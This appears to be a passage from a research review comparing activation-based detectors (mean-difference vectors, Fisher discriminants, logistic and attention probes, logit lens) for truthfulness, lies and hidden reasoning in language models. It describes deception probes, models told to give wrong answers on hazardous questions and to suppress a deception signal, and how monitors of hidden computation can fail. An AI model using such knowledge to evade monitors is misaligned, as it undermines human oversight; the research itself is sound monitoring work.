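The distinction also matters for removing a property from activations. Fel and colleagues show that deleting the component along a filter generally leaves information that a new linear probe can use. In the two-number example, deleting the component along the discriminant still allows a new probe to reach an AUROC of 0.75. Deleting the component along the mean difference instead makes the class averages equal and gives an AUROC of 0.5. So if a detector stops working after its own direction is deleted, a new probe may still be able to detect the property.

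### The same directions on a new task

Suppose a researcher builds these detectors on the copying task and then uses them, with the same weights, on silent sums over a row of dots. The noise is still Σ = diag(4, 0.25), but only one of the two components of the mean difference carries over. The AUROCs are:

| Direction | Original task, Δμ = (2, 1) | New task, Δμ = (2, 0) | New task, Δμ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
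| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Direction for λ = 1, (1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fisher discriminant, (0.5, 4) | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

If only the first component remains, the mean difference is the better detector, and its 0.76 is about as high as any linear detector could score on that task. If only the second remains, the discriminant is far better. On the original task, both directions separate the average scores by 5. The first component contributes 4 of that 5 for the mean difference, and the second contributes 4 for the discriminant, so each direction loses most of its signal when its main component disappears.

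The direction for λ = 1 is never the best of the three, but its lowest score is 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.62 for the others. It may therefore be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which component will survive, although this result depends on the invented numbers.

If the first component of Δμ stays at 2, the mean difference does better than the discriminant once the second component falls below about 0.35. A change in the noise can also reverse the ranking. If Δμ stays at (2, 1) but the variance of the second number rises from 0.25 to 4, the AUROC of the discriminant drops to 0.67, while that of the mean difference falls only to 0.79. If the variance of the first number rises from 4 to 16 instead, the AUROC of the mean difference falls to 0.67, while that of the discriminant is still 0.89.

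For hidden computation, it matters which component comes from the computation and which from a confound. The instruction to do a sum might cause the large, noisy change in the first number, while the sum itself causes the small, steady change in the second. The discriminant would then do better on a new task without that instruction. But the small, steady change could equally come from the wording of the prompt, in which case the discriminant would mostly detect wording. Both cases give the same Δμ and Σ on the original task, and so the same AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.94.

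The mean difference can do better than a logistic probe under real shifts. In a test of truthfulness on medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the mean difference had an AUROC 0.07 higher on average than a logistic probe on the style of text furthest from the training data. The formulas can't settle which detector transfers better, because they give the best direction for a known Δμ and Σ, and the original task doesn't determine their values on another task.

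## Which direction detects a property better

In theory, the Fisher discriminant detects a property better than the mean difference on examples like the training data, but only if the covariance is known. On real activations, the mean difference does much worse in some comparisons and ties in others. These comparisons cover truthfulness, sentiment, lies and topics, not hidden computation itself.

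### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the mean difference as a truth detector in *The Geometry of Truth* and called it a mass-mean probe. In their tests on true and false statements, it identified a direction for truth better than other linear probes did.

The name "mass-mean probe" covers two detectors. The plain version computes the projection score Δμ · h. The corrected version first multiplies Δμ by Σ⁻¹, which gives the Fisher discriminant. Marks and Tegmark intended the corrected version for test data from the same distribution as the training data. Later authors cite their paper for either version, so a result for a "mass-mean probe" is hard to interpret without the formula.

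Another early comparison, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023), used pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant situation than the other. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, logistic regression was the most accurate method, picking the more pleasant sentence about 83% of the time. A direction made from just the words "Love" and "Hate" was right about 78% of the time, and random directions about 60%. But in later layers, the logistic regression direction steered the model less well than the mean difference did.

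### Detection and steering along one family

Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at both ends of their family, and those in between, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed Δμ and Σ from half of the questions and reviews and tested on the rest. They used the activation at the last token of each text, from a layer a little under halfway through the model.

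In all six combinations of model and property, detection was best with λ between τ and 3τ. At λ = τ, the measured covariance gets the same weight as a spherical one with the same total variance. The best directions had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference.

The low end of that range comes from Gemma, where the mean difference scored 0.60 on truthfulness and 0.63 on sentiment. Most of its length there seems to lie along directions unrelated to either property. Even the highest mean-difference score, 0.89, was well below the lowest score among the best detectors.

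Comparing directions for steering is harder because a stronger push increases both the intended effect and the side effects. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same average side effect. They measured this as the shift in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

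Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction clearly beat the mean difference. On sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better.

Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose only the part of a push that lies along Δμ changes the behaviour. A direction at the discriminant end has a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with Δμ, and for the same side effect, a push along it can be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong as one along Δμ. For truthfulness at λ = τ, this predicts 38% of the mean difference's effect in Llama and 33% in Qwen and Gemma. The measured values were 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma, so the prediction is roughly right for Qwen, too high for Llama and much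 too low for Gemma.

The detection texts and steering prompts also differed. For example, detection used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained 24 words of it and an unfinished sentence. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, different directions still worked best for detection and steering in all six combinations. However, the advantage of an intermediate direction on sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The matched reviews were also shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effects of matching and length.

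They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, property and layer, the best range for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best range for detection did, although the two ranges overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The choice of layer mattered little for detection from three-eighths of the way through the model onwards, where the best AUROC for a given model and property varied by at most 0.04.

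### Moving a direction to another model

A direction from Llama has no meaning in Gemma without a map between their activations. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts. To use Llama's detector on Gemma, they converted Gemma's activation into an estimated Llama activation and scored that. A steering vector from Llama has to be mapped the other way, from Llama's activations to Gemma's, so detection and steering need different maps.

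The transferred detectors kept 81–91% of the target model's own AUROC, counting only the part above 0.5. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the detector in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison favors the detectors, because AUROC changes little near 1. The detectors kept 65–79% when measured by the gap between average scores in units of their spread, which is higher than the steering figure in nine of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The 12 cases also share the same three models, so they are far from independent.

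### A property of the model's state

Sadeghi and Becker also tried to detect whether a model could answer a factual question correctly, which is closer to hidden computation than truthfulness and sentiment, since those are properties of the text. They had each model answer 4,000 questions six times, labelled each question by whether any answer was right, and read the activation before the model had written anything. At the main layer, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.92–0.95. Cross-validation chose λ from 3τ to 32τ, which put the direction somewhat closer to the mean difference than for truthfulness.

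This result is weaker than it sounds because of how the questions were labeled. In 68–92% of the questions without a correct answer, the model had said that it didn't know, so the detector may mostly have predicted that the model would decline to answer. The researchers also tried to separate wrong answers that the model kept repeating from wrong answers that varied between attempts. On that task, a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.69–0.87, compared with 0.59–0.71 for the activation detector. Evaluations of detectors of hidden computation should include the same kind of baseline, since the output probabilities may already contain the signal.

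Sadeghi and Becker list several other limits. They studied only three properties, mostly at one layer per model. They tested the truthfulness directions only on the dataset they used to compute them. Their detectors come from a formula, so the results may not hold for trained logistic probes. They also measured steering by changes in likelihood, which need not change the answer a model gives.

### A tie across 500 concepts

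*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many more properties and found no such gap in detection. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept had 72 training texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't. The test texts included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

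| Method | Detection (average AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The steering score combines another model's ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The mean difference and the probe did not differ significantly as detectors, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Neither steered nearly as well as asking for the concept in a prompt.

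The mean difference and the probe tie on AUROC, but they may differ when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, and measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged. The mean difference scored 0.71–0.79 across the four layers and the probe 0.68–0.73. Wu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1, so a monitor with a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

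The principal component's weak result matters because researchers also use that component as a steering vector. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented content. In Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression at the best layer classified 92.8% of examples correctly, while a principal component of activation differences classified only 77.3% correctly. How well a steering vector detects a property may therefore depend on how it is computed.

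### Why the two studies disagree

One candidate is pooling, the step that turns the scores of many tokens into one score for a text. Wu and colleagues trained on every token, and describe the text's score as the highest token score in one place and as the average in another. Averaging can change which direction wins. Take the example with Δμ = (2, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), and suppose that the noise in the first number is independent from token to token, while the noise in the second is the same throughout a text. Using directions fitted to single tokens, the AUROCs are:

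| Tokens averaged | Mean difference | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 16 | over 0.99 | 0.96 |

The discriminant gives the first number little weight because that number is noisy at a single token. Averaging across tokens removes most of the noise, so the low weight then makes detection worse. A discriminant refitted to the averages would do as well as the mean difference.

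Sadeghi and Becker also tested pooling. When they kept the direction from the last token but took the highest score over all tokens, AUROC fell by 0.05–0.10 for truthfulness and 0.04–0.08 for sentiment. When they averaged the activations and recomputed the direction, AUROC changed by less than 0.02. But they picked the best direction for each method, so we can't tell from these figures whether pooling helps the mean difference perform as well as the other directions.

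The type of concept probably matters as well. In *AxBench*, a classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.914, which leaves little room for one activation detector to beat another. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept and the Gemma model under test wrote those without it, so differences in style could make detection easier for every method. Truthfulness is much harder to detect from word counts. But the type of concept can't be the whole explanation, because sentiment is usually clear from the words of a review, and Gemma's mean difference still scored only 0.63 on it.

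The number of examples affects the discriminant more than it affects the mean difference. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for the error in an estimated covariance. If every direction has a true variance of 1, the estimated variances range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. With four times as many examples as dimensions, they range from 0.25 to 2.25. Inverting them would give some directions nine times the weight of others when all should be weighted equally. The 144 texts per concept in *AxBench* contain perhaps 14,000 tokens, but tokens from the same text are far from independent, so they amount to fewer independent examples.

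Regularisation can limit this damage. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared hallucination detectors in three models of about 7 billion parameters. A discriminant with a regularised covariance closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional classifier and one using all dimensions. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of 12 more complicated designs clearly beat it. Removing the mean-difference direction reduced detection to chance, but that doesn't show that the mean difference is the best detector.

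Wu and colleagues also regularised their probe by fixing its weights to length 1 and tuning the weight decay (a pull towards zero) and the number of training passes on ten concepts. Strong regularisation could have turned the probe into the mean difference, which would explain the tie. The steering scores of 0.239 and 0.098 are evidence against this, because two nearly identical directions should steer about equally well. It seems more likely that *AxBench* compares two different directions that both detect easy concepts well.

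A difference in preprocessing can also be mistaken for an advantage of training. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* standardises the activations for logistic regression but uses raw activations for the mean difference. In the two-number example, standardising alone raises the AUROC of the mean difference from 0.81 to 0.94, almost exactly matching the discriminant. Standardising would usually help less with real activations, because their dimensions are correlated and standardising doesn't correct for that. Even so, a fair test should include a mean difference computed from standardised activations.

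On medical questions, too, the mean difference and a logistic probe had similar AUROCs on held-out facts in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, in every style of text except clinical notes. Those results used the last token of the question. At the first token of the answer, both detectors were weaker, and the mean difference led by 0.027 on average. Which detector does better can therefore depend on the token used.

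### Probe families on different kinds of lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several families of detectors on lies. They trained them on examples that included 1,000 samples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive responses, and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The test lies differ from the training lies, so this study can't settle which detector wins on familiar data. It does show how small the differences between detectors can be next to the effect of changing the data. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, about two-thirds of the way through its layers:

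| Detector | Claims about itself | Hiding the user's gender | Wrong answers under harmful prompts | Denying hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Plain mass-mean probe | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Two directions (truth and negation) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Quadratic classifier | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression trained on the same test set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

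Logistic regression beat the mass-mean probe clearly on the first column and by less on the second. On the last two, both probes ranked lies below honest answers more often than not. The quadratic classifier, which can also use products of activation values, was no better overall. The last row shows results from training on half of each test set and testing on the other half. Its activations were also taken after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive, so the advantage doesn't come only from training on similar data.

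Moustafa and colleagues trained separate logistic probes on three kinds of lies (fabrications, omissions and exaggerations). The best kind to train on depended on the test set and the layer, and training on a mixture of all three was never best. They ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Their results also show that high recall (the true positive rate) can be misleading. When the model made claims about itself, the mass-mean probe caught 90% of its lies at the default threshold. But the probe's AUROC was 0.44, so it must also have flagged at least half of the honest answers, because flagging fewer would have made the area under the ROC curve larger.

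### When the test data resemble the training data

On familiar data, the choice comes down to how much separation the mean difference gives up and how much the discriminant loses by estimating Σ. Define separation as the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. The mean difference then keeps this fraction of the best possible separation:

f = ‖Δμ‖² / √(ΔμᵀΣΔμ × ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)

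The fraction is 1 when Σ stretches Δμ without turning it, because the two directions are then the same. In the two-number example it is 0.55. If scores are Gaussian, the AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.97 for truthfulness in Gemma correspond to a fraction of only about 0.13, so correcting for the covariance could improve detection a great deal.

An unregularised discriminant loses some separation because of error in its estimate of Σ. With Gaussian data, a known Δμ and more examples (n) than dimensions (d), it keeps about √(1 − d/n) of the best separation. If the mean difference keeps a fraction f of the best separation, the discriminant overtakes it once n exceeds d/(1 − f²). For activations with 7,000 dimensions, that means roughly 10,000 examples if f is 0.55, and 37,000 if f is 0.9.

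Few studies of silent sums would have that many labelled runs, but a regularised discriminant needs far fewer. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, and their directions near λ = τ still reached 0.96 or more. A researcher with 300 labelled runs could compute the whole family of directions, including the mean difference, and choose among them using held-out runs. With 100 held-out runs, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03. The differences between directions can be estimated more precisely than that because every direction is scored on the same runs, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 would still be weak grounds for preferring one.

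## Reading computation that leaves no trace in the text

A search of the literature found no study that scores a mean-difference vector and a trained probe on the same hidden-computation data. Sadeghi and Becker compare the two directly, but mainly on truthfulness and sentiment. Researchers have tested detectors of hidden computation one kind at a time, and some of the best results come from a method that needs no training.

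### Filler tokens as a test for presence

Filler tokens are useful for studying hidden computation because the same dots or numbers follow every question, so they contain no information about a particular answer. If a model answers more accurately with them, without writing out any reasoning, useful computation must have happened in its activations.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models this way, using 1,000 questions per task and ten worked examples in each prompt. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. These are some of the results with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler:

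| Model | Five to seven nested operations | Product of two four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

A model that gains nothing from filler may still do a lot of computation that it doesn't write out. GPT-5.5 multiplied correctly 98.5% of the time without filler or written working, so filler could barely improve its accuracy. The effect also depends on the kind of filler and on the prompt. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without worked examples, filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi lowered its accuracy, but the same filler raised it when the prompt included ten examples.

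Claude Opus 4.6 improved by much more than 13 points on nested operations, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but this gain is probably inflated. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its attempts with filler, and the researchers discarded those attempts, which probably left the easier questions. They could measure this effect in Opus 4.5. When that model could write out its reasoning, it did so in 61% of attempts and got 67% of the remaining questions right. When they started its reply with "Answer:" to prevent this, it got 57% right.

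Filler tokens can improve accuracy even when they can't attend to anything before them, so a real gain may not come from computation on the question. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers with no worked examples, its accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with filler that couldn't attend to earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may help by changing token positions or redistributing attention.

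Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in two models with public weights, on tasks chosen because each has a known intermediate value:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| One letter of an unnamed city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

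Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally on the first task, but accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. On atomic numbers, counting filler changed DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right on 9% of all test-set questions. The overall gain was small and fell below 9 points, so the filler must also have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

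Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second, hidden task. The system prompt told it to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. With filler, Opus did this for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5%, and was no less accurate on the questions it answered with a number. The rule can be checked without multiplying, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit. On rules based on division by 3 or 7, filler helped Opus by only about a percentage point. Filler raised Qwen3-235B from 0% to 98.8% on the odd-product rule, but its multiplication got much worse, so it had probably found a shortcut.

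Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, propose a score for the presence of hidden reasoning that doesn't depend on filler. It compares a model's behaviour and internal measurements under a neutral prompt with those from two other runs, one where the model is told to reason step by step and one where it is told to answer directly. A positive score means the neutral run looks more like the step-by-step run than the direct-answer run. On two reasoning benchmarks, Singh and colleagues report scores of +1.79 to +2.38 for Qwen3-4B Instruct. However, an unadjusted version of the score was also high for single-step sums and for looking up a number, which involve hardly any steps to hide. The direct-answer baseline can also fail. When told not to reason, the Thinking version of the model still wrote about 575 tokens of reasoning on average,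 compared with about 24 for Instruct. Singh and colleagues say the score doesn't prove that a hidden reasoning trace exists.

### Copying a sentence while thinking of something else

A variant of the copying task replaces the silent sum with a word. The prompt asks the model to write out a sentence while either thinking about something, such as mirrors, or avoiding thinking about it. Anthropic first ran this test on its Claude models, and other researchers have since repeated it on 14 open-weight models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

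The detector is a concept vector, which researchers build much like a steering vector. They record the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about mirrors" and subtract the average activation for other words. They then measure the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations while the model copies the sentence. For comparison, they repeat the measurement with vectors for unrelated words.

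In all 14 models, the instruction to think about the word raised the similarity above the range for unrelated words. The instruction not to think about it left the similarity close to that range, though often slightly above it. This difference generally appeared in the second half of the layers. Leaving aside the last token, the Qwen and Gemma models were very likely to copy the sentence correctly under either instruction, so a reader couldn't have told from the text which one they had been given.

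Both prompts contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain the gap. The difference between affirming and denying something might still explain it, so the researchers tested pairs such as "There is such thing as mirrors" and "There is no such thing as mirrors", and found a much smaller gap. The effect showed no clear trend with model size and appeared even in the smallest model. This suggests a simple mechanism, such as attention treating the named word as important, rather than sophisticated control of thought.

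So a vector made by subtracting averages can detect content that never reaches the output. But the prompt contained the word, so the model only had to keep it active. Anthropic's test with 3² − 2 is closer to hidden computation because "seven" appeared in Claude's activations but not in the prompt.

If an instruction can change a model's activations, a model might also be able to hide from a detector. The study of the 14 models tested this with a probe for deception. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were told to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge, and were then given added instructions, such as one to suppress the deception signal. None of these lowered the probe's scores, and the models kept giving wrong answers. This result covers only deception, and a model trained to evade a probe might do better than one merely asked to.

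### Reading hidden values without labels

Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that needs no labelled examples. It applies the logit lens at every filler token in layers 30 to 60, subtracts the average across questions, adds up the highest remaining scores over layers and positions, and keeps the 50 top-scoring vocabulary tokens. A second language model, the judge, receives this list without the question or the answer and predicts what the first model was computing.

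The table gives the share of questions for which the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For sums of two atomic numbers, both atomic numbers had to be among the top two.

| Task and model | Logit lens alone | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two atomic numbers, Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
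| City or element name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| City or element name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and they allow two guesses. On one-fact sums, the lens ranked the right number first in 63% of cases, and its other candidates were often the number given in the question or the final sum.

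Brauer and colleagues checked why the judge contributes a lot in some rows. When they gave it another question's list, it was right at most about 1% of the time, so it wasn't guessing from the type of task. Removing everything but numbers from DeepSeek V3's lists for two atomic numbers cut the judge's accuracy from 82% to 36%. When they instead kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge was still right 39% of the time, presumably because it worked out the atomic numbers from element names in the list, which also appear in the question. Some of the 82% may therefore reflect the judge's knowledge of chemistry rather than values DeepSeek V3 had computed.

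The equations avoid this problem. Their variables have meaningless names, and the model has to calculate the value that the decoder looks for. The judge added almost nothing, and the lens alone found the value in 82% of cases. This is probably the best evidence in the study that a simple readout can recover a computed value. (Separating computed values from copied ones takes further tests.)

The lens also shows how filler changes the computation. Without filler, the values in a system of equations appear one after another through the layers at the answer token. With 25 dots, they appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its working, each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler therefore seems to spread out the model's usual single-pass computation, although Brauer and colleagues compared the patterns only by eye and on one task.

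The logit lens is an untrained baseline for both steering vectors and linear probes, because it also uses directions. The output layer contains a list of weights for each of roughly 129,000 vocabulary tokens, and the score for "35" is the dot product of the rescaled activation with the weights for "35". A researcher could also make a mean-difference vector for hidden values of 35, or train a probe to recognise them, but both would require labelled runs. If such a detector ranked the right value first in 60% of the one-fact sums, the labels would have added nothing, since the lens does so in 63% without them.

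The lens also can't be fitted to the labels, because it uses output weights that the model's developers fixed before anyone chose the task. If a trained detector finds a value where the lens doesn't, the value may be real, but the detector needs stronger controls than the lens does.

The lens can only detect what the output layer can express, so it would miss computation in attention patterns or in directions that have no effect on vocabulary scores. There may also be no single token for a general state such as "working something out". Brauer and colleagues expect an intent to deceive to be harder to decode for the same reason. Vectors and probes would be most useful in these cases, but these are also the cases where researchers find it hardest to label training data.

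Baherwani and colleagues did train probes on filler activations. Their task was to count the variables in a piece of code, and the probes tried to predict the correct count from the average activation over the filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Animal names had improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy on this task a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. The probes showed a similar difference:

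| Layer | No filler | Fibonacci numbers | Animal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 15 | 49% | 50% | 59% |
| 30 | 53% | 54% | 67% |
| 75 | 56% | 55% | 70% |

A probe on any single filler token found no meaningful signal, which favours averaging across tokens on this task. In Brauer and colleagues' sums, by contrast, the values appeared at particular dots. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 questions and a standard error of about 4 points. The lead for animal names at layer 75 is probably real, but the smaller differences may not be. It's also unclear whether the probes read a count that the model had computed or did some of the counting themselves.

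### Answers that form before the written reasoning

A model that writes a chain of thought may compute its answer before stating it in the text. The answer is then hidden only temporarily, so researchers can label it easily by waiting for the model to finish and using what it wrote.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) read the activation at the colon after "Let's think step by step", before the model has written anything. They call their detector a linear probe, but it is the difference between the mean activations of runs that end in "yes" and runs that end in "no". They built it from 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. They also shuffled which answer was option A, so that the vector couldn't just detect the answer's letter.

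Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable. It was 0.81–0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and 0.69–0.88 for logical deduction. These figures come from the layer that scored best on the test questions, so they are slightly optimistic.

Cox and colleagues attribute the low scores on logic to models working out those answers during the written reasoning, which helps most on that task. The results for individual models don't fit this explanation well. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic from 65% to 90%, yet its AUROC was the highest of the five models, at 0.88. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from written reasoning, yet it had the lowest AUROC, at 0.69. A larger model may form a better first guess and also make better use of written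 steps.

*Therefore I am. I Think* examines a similar question about decisions to call a tool, but with logistic regression. Before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.90 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three. Detection got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The early reading agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time, so some decisions changed during the reasoning.

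We can't rank the detectors from these two studies, because their models and tasks differ. But the steering vector in *Therefore I am. I Think* comes from the same early activations, so scoring held-out runs along it would let us compare them with almost no extra work. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed both directions, so their data would allow the same comparison just as easily.

Both early-answer studies read activations at fixed points in the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, needed a detector that works anywhere in a long chain of thought. They used DeepSeek-R1 and multiple-choice questions with four options, mostly from a benchmark of general knowledge called MMLU-Redux. On 528 held-out questions from it, they compared three probes trained to predict the model's final choice:

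| Detector | Average accuracy over the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one token | 32% |
| Attention probe | 88% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28% |

Chance was about 28%. An attention probe is a linear probe with learned pooling. It learns one set of weights that determines how much each token counts, and another that turns the weighted average activation into a score for each option. The control with random labels suggests that the probe wasn't just solving the questions or memorising the training set.

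The gap between 32% and 88% is far larger than any gap Wu and colleagues found between mean-difference vectors and linear probes. The linear probe seems to fail because the answer isn't present at every token. A mean-difference vector read at one arbitrary token would probably fail for the same reason, although Boppana and colleagues didn't test one. For a monitor that scans long texts, choosing which tokens to read may matter more than choosing between a vector and a probe.

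Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe with two methods that don't read activations. In one, a language model read the chain of thought so far and identified which answer it pointed to. On MMLU-Redux, the probe identified the answer much earlier than this method did. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90% from the start and never fell below that, even while the probed model was still comparing the alternatives in its text.

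The other method was to stop DeepSeek-R1 partway and make it answer at once. This did about as well as the probe, and when the two disagreed at the start of the reasoning, the forced answer was right more often. Someone who can interrupt the model may therefore not need a detector to find an early answer. But the probe takes little enough compute to run on every token, and it doesn't disturb the model's reasoning.

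### Moving hidden values from one question to another

The decoders show that a value is in the activations. Brauer and colleagues tested whether it affects the answer by moving it between runs of DeepSeek V3. A language model stores a record for each token in its key-value cache, which later tokens can read through attention. The researchers ran the model on pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the atomic number of silicon plus 93. They then replaced the cached record for the dots in one run with the record from the other, and changed nothing else.

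With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token and became the model's answer 13% of the time. For systems of equations, the other question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place. The model's answer changed in 35% of those cases but became the other question's answer in only 6%, so when the transplant changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation without replacing its result.

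The low rate of complete swaps makes sense, since the model could still read the original question directly. The filler affects the answer but doesn't determine it alone. Measuring the effect by rank makes it look large, because an answer can climb 80 places and still have a small probability.

A finer test gives stronger evidence than decoding alone that the logit lens can show where values affect the output. Brauer and colleagues took sums of two atomic numbers and changed only the first. The lens could read that number reasonably often at 12 of the 53 filler positions (the dots and the formatting around them). Transplanting just those 12 raised the other answer by 65 places, while transplanting all 53 raised it by 70. Transplanting the remaining 41 raised it by only 12 places and never swapped the answer. The second number gave a similar result.

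Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiment is harder to interpret. They ran Qwen3-235B with Fibonacci filler and replaced the filler activations at one layer with those from animal names. The replacement recovered 95% of the difference in accuracy between the two fillers at layer 0, all of it at layer 30, and 54% at layer 50. At layer 70, it slightly lowered accuracy.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but an almost complete recovery at layer 0 would be expected wherever the useful work happens. An activation at that layer encodes little more than the token itself, so replacing it is nearly the same as giving the model animal names in the first place. The decline after layer 30 is more informative, because it suggests that useful information moves from the filler to later tokens mostly between layers 30 and 70. A detector reading the filler after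 layer 70 may therefore find information that no longer affects the answer.

Liang and Pan (2026) found a clear case of hidden computation in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* They studied a three-layer model trained to reason in six steps of activations instead of words. Each problem begins with a multiplication and an addition, and the result is reduced to its remainder after division by 50. A second calculation then uses that remainder. A linear probe could read the remainder with nearly complete confidence at all six steps.

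Liang and Pan then changed one of the inputs to the first calculation, which made the answer wrong, and tried to correct it by restoring the original activation at a single position. Restoring it at the marker just before the first step could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring it at the first step recovered about 80%, and at the second about 70%, but restoring it at later steps recovered nothing. A detector at the last step would have found the right value there, even though that value no longer affected the answer.

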